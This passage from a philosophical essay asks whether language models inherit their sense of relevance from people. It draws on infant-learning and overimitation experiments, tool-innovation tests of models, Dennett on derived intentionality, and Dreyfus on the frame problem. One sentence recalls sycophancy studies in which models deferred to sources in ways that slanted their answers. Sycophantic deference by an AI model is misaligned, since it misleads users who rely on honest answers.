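The first step is that humans inherit much of their sense of relevance, while the origin claim in step 4 is that models inherit all of theirs. A critic might therefore object that borrowing is harmless only in someone who can also find things out alone. But borrowing everything is compatible with doing well on familiar tasks. A person without a watch who always asks other people the time will be right as often as those people's clocks are, and is stuck only when there is nobody to ask. The boundary claim is about that kind of case.

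### Being shown what matters

A baby who watches an adult switch on a lamp faces something like the frame problem. The adult leans forward, hums, presses a box and is wearing a green jumper, but only pressing the box has anything to do with the light. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), the psychologists Csibra and Gergely proposed that human communication is specially adapted to pass on general knowledge that is "cognitively opaque", meaning that a learner can't tell what an action is for or how it works just by watching. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, they think this kind of teaching evolved because human tools and customs had become so opaque.

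On their account, infants notice signals that an adult is addressing them, such as eye contact. They then expect the adult to refer to something, and assume that what the adult conveys applies to a whole kind of thing, not just the object in front of them. Jacob, in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*, traces this to Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication, in which someone who openly seeks another person's attention signals that they have something relevant to convey. If so, the adult has already selected what is relevant, and the baby doesn't have to rule out the humming and the jumper one at a time, as Dennett's last robot would.

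Some experiments fit this view well. *Social cognition* describes one in which an adult turned on a light by touching a box with their head. Infants quickly learned this odd action if the adult had made eye contact first, but hardly any did otherwise. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* reports that infants of six and a half months followed an adult's gaze after eye contact or baby talk, but not after an eye-catching animation. A later study in Vanuatu by another team found the same preference for communicative signals.

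But Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after the adult looked down and shivered, which attracts attention without addressing anyone. They concluded that a central part of the theory is false. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, found only a few studies that directly compared eye contact with other ways of getting an infant's attention, and their results conflict.

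The parity argument doesn't depend on natural pedagogy, because infants in all these experiments learned from an adult where to look. The dispute is about whether they also recognise that somebody is teaching them. If they instead just follow whatever grabs their attention, they are somewhat more like a model in pretraining, which adjusts to every sentence whether or not anyone wrote it to teach.

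The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a critic of natural pedagogy, argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn ways of thinking from one another as well as facts and skills. Her clearest example is reading, which is too recent for natural selection to have produced, so every reader has acquired a new mental ability from other people. Heyes thinks imitation and the ability to understand other minds develop in a similar way. *The cultural evolution of teaching* supports this account and attributes infants' readiness to learn to general social tendencies. It also suggests that human teaching uses ancient mechanisms of reinforcement learning, which would make a parent's approval a little like the reward in preference training.

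On Csibra and Gergely's account, natural selection supplied part of the human sense of relevance (Dennett has argued that it also supplied human purposes). People get more of that sense from one another on Heyes's account. Step 1 is true either way, since its claim is limited to "much".

### Copying steps that do nothing

People also adopt mistaken judgments of relevance from others. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) had 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watch a person get food out of a box. The person pushed a rod into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, where it reached the food. Half of the chimpanzees started with an opaque box, which hid the barrier. When they used the rod themselves, a median of 59% of their insertions went into the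 top hole. This fell to 6% when they switched to a clear box and could see the barrier. The other chimpanzees started with the clear box and mostly skipped the useless step from the start.

Horner and Whiten gave the same boxes to 16 children aged three and four, with a sticker as the reward. The children who started with the opaque box made 71% of their insertions in the top hole, and 80% once the box was clear. The children who started with the clear box also copied the useless step. In a pilot study, children had said they thought the game was about copying. So in the main study the experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker and then left the room, but they still copied her.

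Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried much harder to stop children from copying steps that obviously do nothing, which they call "overimitation". They first trained children aged three to five to spot such steps. An adult would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, and the children earned praise for saying that the feather was unnecessary. Then the adult used one useful and one useless action to get a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object. Depending on the object, the children's odds of then performing the useless action themselves were between 5 and 147 times those of children who had not watched the adult.

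The children kept copying even after they were told the study was over. The experimenter gave them a prize, pretended to be in a hurry, and asked them to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. With two of the three objects, copying did not clearly drop. In another version, he warned children beforehand that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out, but this made no measurable difference.

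Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically assume an adult's purposeful actions are causally necessary. But children rarely copied a useless action when it was performed on a separate object that did not touch the one containing the turtle. They apparently trusted the adult about how a strange device worked, but not enough to believe that a mechanism could act at a distance.

Children might also copy a step that they know does nothing. Horner and Whiten suggested that they may do so because they see that the adult performed it on purpose. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) set another explanation beside the causal one: children take the demonstration to show how everybody ought to do it. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* mentions clinking glasses, which doesn't help people drink. On this account, children have a second task, doing things the way people around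 them do. The useless step is relevant to that task, which they also learned about from the adult.

*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor used both useful and useless actions to get the reward out. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied all the useless ones, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody had set out to show them anything.

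### Practices whose point nobody can state

Outside the laboratory, people often can't see which steps matter, so this habit is less foolish than it looks with a transparent box. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the solids from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the root would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough cyanide would remain to do harm over many years. People who follow such recipes usually can't say what each step is for.

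A cook who, like the chimpanzees, dropped every step that didn't seem to contribute would save days of work but slowly poison her family. By the time anyone fell ill, nobody would connect the illness with the missing step. The two days of waiting are relevant to making the food safe, and the cook knows to include them only because other people do.

Much of what people know about more ordinary matters has the same source. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that children readily learn concepts such as oxygen and god without any evidence of their own. Most adults have no better evidence about oxygen, yet they correctly treat it as relevant when they smother a fire in a pan.

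Even Dreyfus gives the first step some philosophical support. In *Being-in-the-World* (1991), his commentary on Heidegger, he stresses that everyday significance is public. He translates Heidegger's term *das Man* as "the one", as in "one eats soup with a spoon". A spoon is for eating because that is what one does with spoons, and each person picks this up from others while growing up, rather than starting with private meanings and then comparing them with other people's.

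On this reading, Dreyfus can object to how a model got its sense of relevance from other people, but not to the mere fact that it did. A child learns to use a spoon by eating with other people and picks up many norms that never become explicit, such as how far to lean over the bowl, while a model gets descriptions of meals. This difference brings back his argument that people can pick up such practices only because they have bodies and needs.

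### How a child differs from a model

The girl who learns to prepare manioc is going to eat it, so the poison has an intrinsic significance for her that it can't have for a model. But this doesn't help her find out which steps are relevant, because the harm comes too slowly for her to learn from it. A child who burns her tongue on hot soup, by contrast, learns at once and without being told that temperature matters. Needs give people an independent source of relevance where the consequences are quick and easy to trace, but elsewhere people depend on others almost as much as a model does.

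Children also choose whom to copy. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that their choice depends on how familiar, old and trustworthy the other person is. Pretraining, by contrast, applies the same measure of error to a careful manual and a careless forum post, although developers filter the text beforehand. But children are not always selective. In the over-imitation experiments with kind and unkind demonstrators, they copied both equally and came to prefer the kind ones only when they knew there was more than one way to do the task. Trained models can also favor some sources over others. In one of the sycophancy studies discussed earlier, they gave more weight to a seemingly reliable source than to the user.

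A teacher looking at the same thing as a child can see the child hesitate over the wrong piece and point to the right one. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, stress that people learn language through interaction that involves several senses at once, while models rely on vastly more text. They argue that human language and a model's output are alike only in function. A cookbook writer chooses what to say with a learner in mind, but can't notice when a particular learner has misunderstood. Preference training gives a model feedback on its own writing, though often only as a choice between two answers.

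Comparing a model's training with childhood may be a mistake. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* notes that children do not learn by reading the internet over and over and predicting each word. It mentions the alternative that training resembles evolution more than development, but adds that there was no experimental work on this idea when the paper appeared. If training does resemble evolution more, the puzzle-box experiments are evidence about people that has no close counterpart in pretraining. They would still support steps 1 to 3, which are only about people.

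The most important difference may be that people can check what they learn. The child with the clear box could have left out the top hole to see what happened. Few did, but somebody in each generation tries something else, and others can then copy the result. The psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik base their account of language models on this difference in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They distinguish transmission, which passes on what others think whether or not it is true, from perception, experiment and theory, which evidence from the world can prove wrong. They grant that children start by believing what people tell them and revise it only when other evidence directly contradicts it. But children can learn in both ways, and Yiu and colleagues think that nothing in the training of language models is designed for the second.

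### Drawing a circle with a teapot

To test this, Yiu and colleagues gave children, adults and models problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is no use for drawing a circle. In a second task, participants only had to say which of the three objects went best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

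The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. Each model received every question six times, with the choices in every possible order, because the order could affect its answer. The average scores were:

| | Which object goes with the usual tool | Which object solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
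| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse at solving the problem than at matching objects, while adults did better at solving the problem. The weakest model scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it was biased against choosing the teapot. Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to discover new uses for tools.

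The figures support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. GPT-4 scored clearly below the adults but only 9.3 points below the children. That gap is less than twice its standard error (a measure of how much it could vary by chance), calculated from the errors given for the two averages. GPT-4 also scored far above the older models, though all of them were trained on text. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores can't show what current models would choose.

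It is also doubtful whether the teapot is new in the required sense. People have always drawn circles by tracing round cups and plates, and plenty of them have written about it. A model that picks the ruler has fallen for an association, much like a model that picks walking because the car wash is near. Its mistake is about relevance, but not in a case without precedent. (Unfamiliar tasks need tests of their own.)

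A second line of experiments used a device and words that were unfamiliar to everyone. A "blicket detector" is an invented machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Some machines need only one blicket, while others need a combination. Four-year-olds played with a virtual version, found out which blocks mattered and used them to set off the machine. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's observations in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and PaLM, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models did not work out the general rule behind the machine.

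The models had the children's evidence, so being unable to touch the blocks doesn't explain why they failed to draw the right conclusion. Being able to act was not sufficient either, since two reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by acting and had far more practice than the children, also did poorly. Some language models named the laboratory's own earlier papers as the source of their answers, which suggests that descriptions of the test were in their training text. If so, the test no longer measured whether those models could discover new causes.

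### Whether the model is the pupil or the library

Yiu and colleagues think it is wrong to treat a model as an individual that might be more or less intelligent than a child. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make the wider case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They compare large models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense a lot of information into a simple and incomplete form. A buyer, for example, can respond to a price without knowing about the mines, harvests and wages that went into it.

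In Farrell and colleagues' example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's answers. This is close to the inheritance view, but it undermines the parity argument, because steps 1 and 4 compare the model to the child who learns, while Farrell and colleagues compare it to the library from which the child learns. A library catalogue helps readers find relevant books, but it would be odd to say that it has inherited their sense of relevance.

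They argue that cultural technologies depend on people who can perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas and set new goals, because without such people there would be nothing worth passing on. They concede that an artificial system could in principle have these abilities, since human brains do. But in early 2025 they thought that all existing systems were very far from having them, and that making models bigger would not change this. In a follow-up five months later, quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved on various metrics but kept to the thesis. In *AI as Social Technology*, he and Cosma Shalizi call it a category error to think that large models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

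The comparison with markets leaves out a model's ability to select information to suit the purpose of a particular request, which is the ability the frame problem is about. The price of timber is the same whether the buyer is building a boat or a bookshelf, but a model asked about timber can mention rot in the first case and sagging in the second. Farrell and colleagues do say that models reorganise information in new ways and don't just store it. But prices and catalogues can't fit the selection to a purpose, so the people who use them have to do it themselves.

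A channel of culture can also be a learner, as a schoolteacher is. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes the code does a little of the checking that Farrell and colleagues reserve for people, at least on tasks where the computer can report a failure. They may still be right that models are not self-motivated, but that concerns whether a model has goals of its own. Step 4 requires only that a model makes judgments of relevance and got them from people.

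### What a critic still has to show

Even if all the differences are real, and models have no needs, no teacher who watches them and little chance to check what they have learned, Step 3 is unaffected because it rests on what people do. A critic who calls a model's judgments defective then has to show that a specific difference makes them worse at some task. The lack of shared attention plausibly makes them worse when a learner is confused and can't say why, and the lack of checking makes them worse wherever most writers are wrong.

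Parity alone does not show that models and people inherit relevance in the same way, or that models will do well where people do. A model could list the steps for preparing bitter manioc as completely as a Tukanoan girl, and both would be relying on somebody else's authority. The model might even be able to explain the two-day wait, because toxicologists have written about cyanide. But if a new variety of the root made the wait unnecessary, somebody would have to discover that by growing and testing it, as the girl could, before anyone else could inherit the shorter recipe.

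## The view that it does not matter whether significance is derived

A girl who prepares manioc learned from other people which steps matter, but unlike a cookbook that lists the same steps, she can be hurt by the poison. Many critics of AI think language models are like the cookbook. Dennett argued that people also get their purposes from elsewhere, which would make this difference much less important than it looks. His argument is about meaning, and it is less clear whether it also applies to significance.

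### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something, and has little to do with doing things on purpose. A note on the fridge that reads "milk" is about milk, but only because people write and read English, so philosophers say that it has derived intentionality. The thought that led someone to write the note seems to have original intentionality, because it was about milk before anyone interpreted it.

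John Searle, who preferred the word "intrinsic", used the distinction against AI. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. Chinese speakers outside the room find his answers sensible, but he does not know what any of the characters are about. Searle concluded that a computer is in the same position and that its symbols are about something only for the people who use it.

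Haugeland discussed the distinction too, as it applies to things people make. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of subjects, but only because people made it for their own use. Putting it on a computer that answers typed questions doesn't seem to change this. Dennett nevertheless counted Haugeland as an ally, someone who doubted that human minds are a special case. (Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn concerns significance, which is a separate matter.)

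Derived intentionality is different from derived significance, although the two look similar and a warning sign has both. Intentionality is being about something, significance is mattering to someone, and a thing can have either without the other. The word "Neptune" refers to a planet even when the person using it has no interest in astronomy, and thirst matters to a newborn who has no word for it.

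### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's 1987 case against original intentionality starts with the coin detector in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the detector into the state that accepts the coin. A worthless metal disc sometimes puts it into the same state, and people then say that the detector has made a mistake. This counts as a mistake only because the detector's designers, owners and users want quarters. Nothing in the detector itself makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and certain discs.

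Suppose someone moves the detector to Panama. It can't tell a US quarter from a Panamanian quarter-balboa minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints made both from the same stock. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the detector has changed. According to Dennett, when the correct coin changes depends on whether somebody has selected the detector for its new job. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, accepting one means nothing at first, at least until someone notices that the detector is useful.

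Searle could agree with all this, because the detector is only a machine, but the disagreement is about people. Dennett imagines a man called Jones who can recognise horses and wakes up on a planet of "schmorses", animals that look just like horses but belong to a different species. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske thought there must be a fact about whether Jones, on seeing one, has a false belief about a horse or a true belief about a schmorse, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thought Jones is like the detector, and that there may be no such fact.

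Even if Dennett is right about what Jones's thought means, significance works differently for Jones than for the detector. When the detector accepts a worthless disc, its owner loses the price of a drink, but the detector is not harmed. A kick from a schmorse hurts Jones just as much whichever animal his thought was about.

### The robot and the sleeper

A defender of original intentionality might say that a coin detector is too simple to prove anything. Dennett therefore imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and arranges to sleep in a cold capsule until 2401. Keeping the capsule in a fixed building would be risky, since somebody might build a motorway through it. So the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger.

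Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete for the same supplies. The robot must therefore decide when to cooperate and form alliances, and it must make its own plans because its owner is asleep. Some of these plans may take a century, and some may even harm the sleeper if another robot persuades this one to give up its mission. Yet anyone who holds that machines have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot, because all its purposes derive from the sleeper's wish to stay alive.

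Dennett then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins had described people in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because they go back to the sleeper, then human purposes are derived too, because they go back to natural selection. Dennett accepts this conclusion but does not think it makes human thoughts meaningless or unreal. If anything has original intentionality, he says, it is natural selection, which has no mind and represents nothing.

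Dennett's view goes further than the parity argument, which is only that people learn much of what is relevant from one another. On his view, people did not originate even hunger and pain, which a critic of the parity argument could cite as purposes that people did not borrow.

### Replies to Dennett

The most obvious reply is that natural selection differs from engineering. The robot could take over the sleeper's purpose, but genes have no purposes to pass on. Dennett raised this problem himself. He answered that selection can favour a trait for a particular reason without anyone having that reason in mind. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. People already accept functions that nobody intended when they say that eyes are for seeing.

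Dennett's argument is a good answer about functions, but for significance it seems to help the critic. Derived significance can mean significance that came from somewhere else, or significance that exists only for somebody else. The pain of a burnt tongue came from natural selection, but it matters to the child, and nothing matters to natural selection. A warning sign has significance only while there is somebody left to warn. The argument shows that something can matter to a being in its own right even though the being's purposes came from outside, but not that this is true of every machine that got its purposes from people.

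It is hard to say whether energy matters to the robot itself. If the sleeper dies in 2200, the robot will presumably keep looking for energy to refrigerate the body. Some people would say that the energy now matters to the robot, which will stop working without it. Enactivists would say that it matters to nobody, because the robot does not produce itself. The question is easier for a language model, at least if Heylighen is right that it does nothing to restore its power after an outage.

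Dretske thought that engineers could build a machine that acquires original intentionality through learning, but not one that has it from the start. In his view, whatever they put in has the function they assigned to it, while states that the machine develops by learning from its surroundings can have functions that nobody assigned.

Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period, when it can be wrong. Nothing marks the end of the learning period. Dennett added that if learning can give a state a function, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, yet the purpose of this behavior is clear enough.

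Language models fit Dretske's account surprisingly well. Nobody writes their internal states by hand, and their learning period has a fairly definite end, because developers normally stop training a model and fix its weights before they release it. On his account, a model might therefore have original intentionality while the cuckoo's inborn urge does not. But having this kind of intentionality isn't the same as having something to lose, since the cuckoo chick can starve and the model can't.

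A more direct reply is that people simply know what they mean. Saul Kripke expressed some sympathy for this when he discussed whether someone could be mistaken about meaning addition by "plus". Dennett thought that people have no special authority over the meaning of their thoughts. The reply is more convincing about significance than about meaning, because people are rarely wrong that something worries them, even though they are often unsure what it is.

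### Libraries and invented names

Gopnik's comparison of models to libraries implies that everything a model writes has derived meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) test this view against the fact that models write sentences nobody has written before. They call the meaning of an author's own words basic and the meaning of copies derivative. For example, if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it.

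Lederman and Mahowald hold that a new sentence can lack meaning even if each of its words has one. A program that copies single words at random from books may, very rarely, produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they think this sentence would be meaningless because the words came together by accident. A program that takes a sentence from a book and swaps one name for another might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of what somebody wrote. Preserving the grammar isn't always enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. They conclude that a model's new sentences have derivative meaning if the model passes on the intelligibility of its training text. Models seem to do this, since a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

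Their test also applies to relevance. If everyone who wrote about chest pain had written at length about shirts, a model trained on their reports would do the same. Its judgment about a new patient can therefore be inherited even though nobody has written about that patient. An original answer is not by itself evidence against the claim that models inherit their sense of relevance.

Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a large part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died by execution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. They did not check the training text, but presumably no one had ever used the name for him, so the model can't have copied the reference. They also describe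 a model drawing a new picture out of keyboard characters and naming its parts, but they did not test this systematically.

They consider four groups of people who might supply the reference:

- Raters might supply it through preference training, but models without that training also write text that seems meaningful.
- Developers might intend the model's words to refer. But then the same model would write meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless text if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences.
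- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had happened to produce the prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but a reader would also understand a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand, which they regard as meaningless.

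It would be simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view Dennett helped develop, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, invented names are evidence that models have such states.

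But simpler programs also invent names that refer. Hospital software can replace every patient's name with a made-up one before researchers see the records. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to a real patient, though nobody would credit the software with intentions. The software's developers intended the new names to stand for the old ones, so the cases are not quite the same. Still, the example suggests that a systematic link between a new name and an old description may be enough for the name to refer.

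Interpretationism comes closer to explaining significance than a theory of reference alone, because it attributes desires to models as well as meaningful words. But it counts as a desire whatever best explains what the model does, so a model can want something that doesn't matter to it. In a guessing game, a desire to hide Robespierre's identity might explain why a model avoids his real name, but if it reveals the name, the user wins and the model is no worse off. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires without being very intelligent. However, these animals can also starve, and interpretationism doesn't require that a being with desires be able to.

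### Using words without having a mind

Perhaps a model doesn't need intentions to use words meaningfully in its own right. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers should ask whether models use words meaningfully, but have instead applied theories of what makes thoughts meaningful. Speakers join a language that already exists, so using it may require less than having a thought of one's own.

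Grindrod adapts an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a community keeps a shared body of information for each name. Producers can add to it because they deal with the person or thing directly, while consumers only use what is there. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet people use it to refer to Aristotle in the fullest sense. Grindrod thinks that models are consumers of every name they use. The distinction between producers and consumers isn't strict, since an influential historian, though a consumer, could spread a falsehood about Aristotle and so change what people associate with his name.

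Ruth Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker's mind. She thinks that words, like organs, have functions because of their history. People keep using a word because the response it produces is useful to both speaker and hearer. The usefulness of the word "fire" helps explain why a model writes it, because the model has learned from many cases in which people used the word for a purpose. It would not help explain the marks if an ant crawling over a beach happened to trace the same word.

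Grindrod grants that words such as "that" and "bank" are a problem for the account, because the speaker's intention often seems to determine what "that" refers to or which meaning of "bank" applies. But for most words, the account explains well how a model's output could mean something without a reader supplying the meaning.

A model's words can be significant without anything mattering to the model. A waiter who tells the kitchen that a guest has a nut allergy passes on a highly relevant fact, but the guest is the one who could die. On Millikan's theory, the word "poison" has survived because people gain from warning one another. A model that writes "poison" uses the word with its proper function but gains nothing from the warning.

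### Functions acquired in training

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the stronger claim that a model's internal states can be about the world, whether or not anyone interprets them. It starts from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad illustrated with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow one definition to the next forever without learning what any word refers to. A language model seems to be in the same position, with lists of numbers in place of words.

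Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution resembles Dretske's. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, biologists can call this an error because the frog's visual system evolved to catch flies. Such a function requires a history of selection, and a model's training provides one. If raters reward true answers, preference training favours internal states that track how things are. They think that pretraining can also do this in limited areas. For example, a model trained on records of a simple game may learn the rules because they help it predict the next move.

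Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a marginal part of training, so it would be odd if it decided whether a model's states are about anything, when pretraining accounts for most of what the model can do. But a small step can make a large difference of this sort, as a signature does to a contract. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, presumably as well as it predicts a real one. Success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model's states are about the world.

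Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what is gained by connecting a model's states to the world if the model still understands nothing, and whether models could be equally successful without the connection. They might be. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) contrasts reference to things with relational grounding, which concerns how representations relate to one another. A model that relates "car wash" to "car" in the right way might tell the user to drive even if neither representation is about any car.

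It is also unclear how far a function acquired in training is the model's own. People set the standard that training applies, but they usually don't decide which internal states will meet it. Similarly, sheepdog breeders keep the dogs that herd well without looking at their brains, so whatever in a dog's brain keeps track of the sheep has a function that nobody assigned to it.

A function of this kind still isn't significance. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but the blood matters to the animal, not the heart. If a model has an internal state with the function of tracking whether the user has a nut allergy, that state can do this correctly or incorrectly. The allergy matters to the user, but showing that it also matters to the model would take a further argument.

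Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, makes a point much like Fenoglio's about commitments. A program that labels pictures may conform to a standard without taking part in the practice of challenging and defending claims. In his view, the organisation running the program must answer for the program's claims, because the program cannot "suffer the consequences". Models today will often defend or withdraw a claim when challenged, so they behave more like participants in that practice, but they still do not suffer the consequences of their claims.

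### Arguments from what models lack

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use the term "games of lack" for arguments like this one, which are based on something that a model supposedly lacks. They reply to eight such arguments, and the supposed lacks include a body, pleasure, intrinsic intentionality, wellbeing and goals. They hold that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent that understands questions and has beliefs and desires.

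These arguments share a form: understanding requires some feature, ChatGPT lacks it, so ChatGPT doesn't understand. One can deny that understanding requires the feature or that ChatGPT lacks it. Cappelen and Dever also treat it as an observation that ChatGPT understands someone who asks for the capital of France, and conclude that if understanding requires the feature, ChatGPT must have it.

Haugeland held that only a being that cares can read. His argument can be reversed to conclude that ChatGPT must care, because it reads. The reversed argument is valid, but a good answer about the capital of France is much better evidence of competence than of caring. Someone who finds it obvious that ChatGPT reads therefore has more reason to reject Haugeland's premise than to conclude that ChatGPT cares.

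Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive about two common fallacies. Critics often conclude that a model is just a text predictor because it predicts text, which is like concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he plays basketball. The inheritance view can lead to the same mistake, since a model that inherited its sense of relevance might also have something else. The second fallacy is treating mistakes as a sign that there is no mind. Young children give irrelevant answers and invent things, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts and feelings. Similarly, when a model tells someone to walk to the car wash, that does not show that nothing matters to it.

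The objection that a language model lacks needs and stakes often has little bearing on whether it can pick out relevant facts. The objection is harder to dismiss when the question is whether anything matters to the model, because that question is about needs and stakes. Goals are less decisive. A chess program has the goal of winning in a useful sense, and this goal makes some moves relevant, but losing a game does the program no harm. So even if ChatGPT has goals, it does not follow that anything is good or bad for it. Someone could answer that getting what one wants is itself a benefit. But then every lost game would leave the chess program worse off, which is a lot to accept in order to show that something matters to a language model.

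## Whether the success of language models answers Dreyfus and the frame problem

Chess programs play superbly although nothing is at stake for them, and people have long cited them against Dreyfus. Dennett told the BBC in 2017 that Dreyfus had been prepared to say that computers would never play good chess because they can't have intuition. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found that Dreyfus's position was more careful. In 1965 he wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess, though he also classed chess as "uncomputable" in practice. The story that he thought no computer could beat a ten-year-old comes from his report that one program had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960.

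One of Dreyfus's claims about common sense has held up well, and another now looks false. A chatbot's good answers are the wrong kind of evidence for judging some of the others.

### Rules, stored facts and recorded games

Dreyfus claimed that programs built from rules and stored facts would not yield common sense, and so far he has been right. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) notes that computers of the 1970s could plan with statements such as ON(BRICK_2, BRICK_3), but that this approach proved fragile and seemed to need an enormous amount of knowledge about the world. Language models do much of what those programs could not, although nobody gives them rules about everyday objects. Their success therefore supports his claim.

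Dreyfus left open the possibility that another kind of machine could succeed. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his early remark that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". That was too pessimistic about the hardware, since language models run on digital computers. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books pointed out that he also thought AI's early failures were inevitable. Nobody has shown that, and some huge collection of rules might have worked.

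Martin and Williams think Dreyfus's argument about chess left out a possibility that matters for language models. On their reconstruction, Dreyfus considered three ways for a program to play. It could follow every line of play to the end, but there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. It could use a mathematical shortcut, but nobody knows one for chess. A 1951 machine called Nimrod used such a shortcut for nim, a game in which players take any number of matches from one row and whoever takes the last match wins. Nimrod wrote the row sizes in binary, added them column by column without carrying, and chose a move that brought the total to zero. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the total is 010, and taking two matches from the row of three makes it 000. Finally, the program could use rules of thumb, but these have exceptions, and Dreyfus thought experts could not put their feel for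 the exceptions into further rules.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, calculated a great deal, but it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. If a position had come up in one of them, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often and with good results, and it sometimes played such a move without calculating at all. It could therefore use the experts' judgment even though no expert had explained it. Martin and Williams think that Dreyfus missed this possibility and that ChatGPT works on the same principle, with human writing in place of recorded games.

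The comparison is good up to a point, but Deep Blue's records helped only with positions that had already occurred. A language model has to answer questions that nobody has asked in quite the same form before, so it needs some way to tell which old cases a new one resembles.

### Relevance without a body

Dreyfus's claim that a machine without a body could not tell which facts are relevant has done much worse. In his 1972 book, he complained that researchers who thought intelligence needed no body were following a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, that treats the body as an obstacle to reason. Barandiaran and Almendros recall that other critics at the time also took the common sense behind skilled conversation to be embodied, and expected any attempt to build it into a machine to fail. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus gave the example of a failed program by Eugene Charniak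 that was meant to understand children's stories. Chatbots that learned mainly from text now discuss such stories easily.

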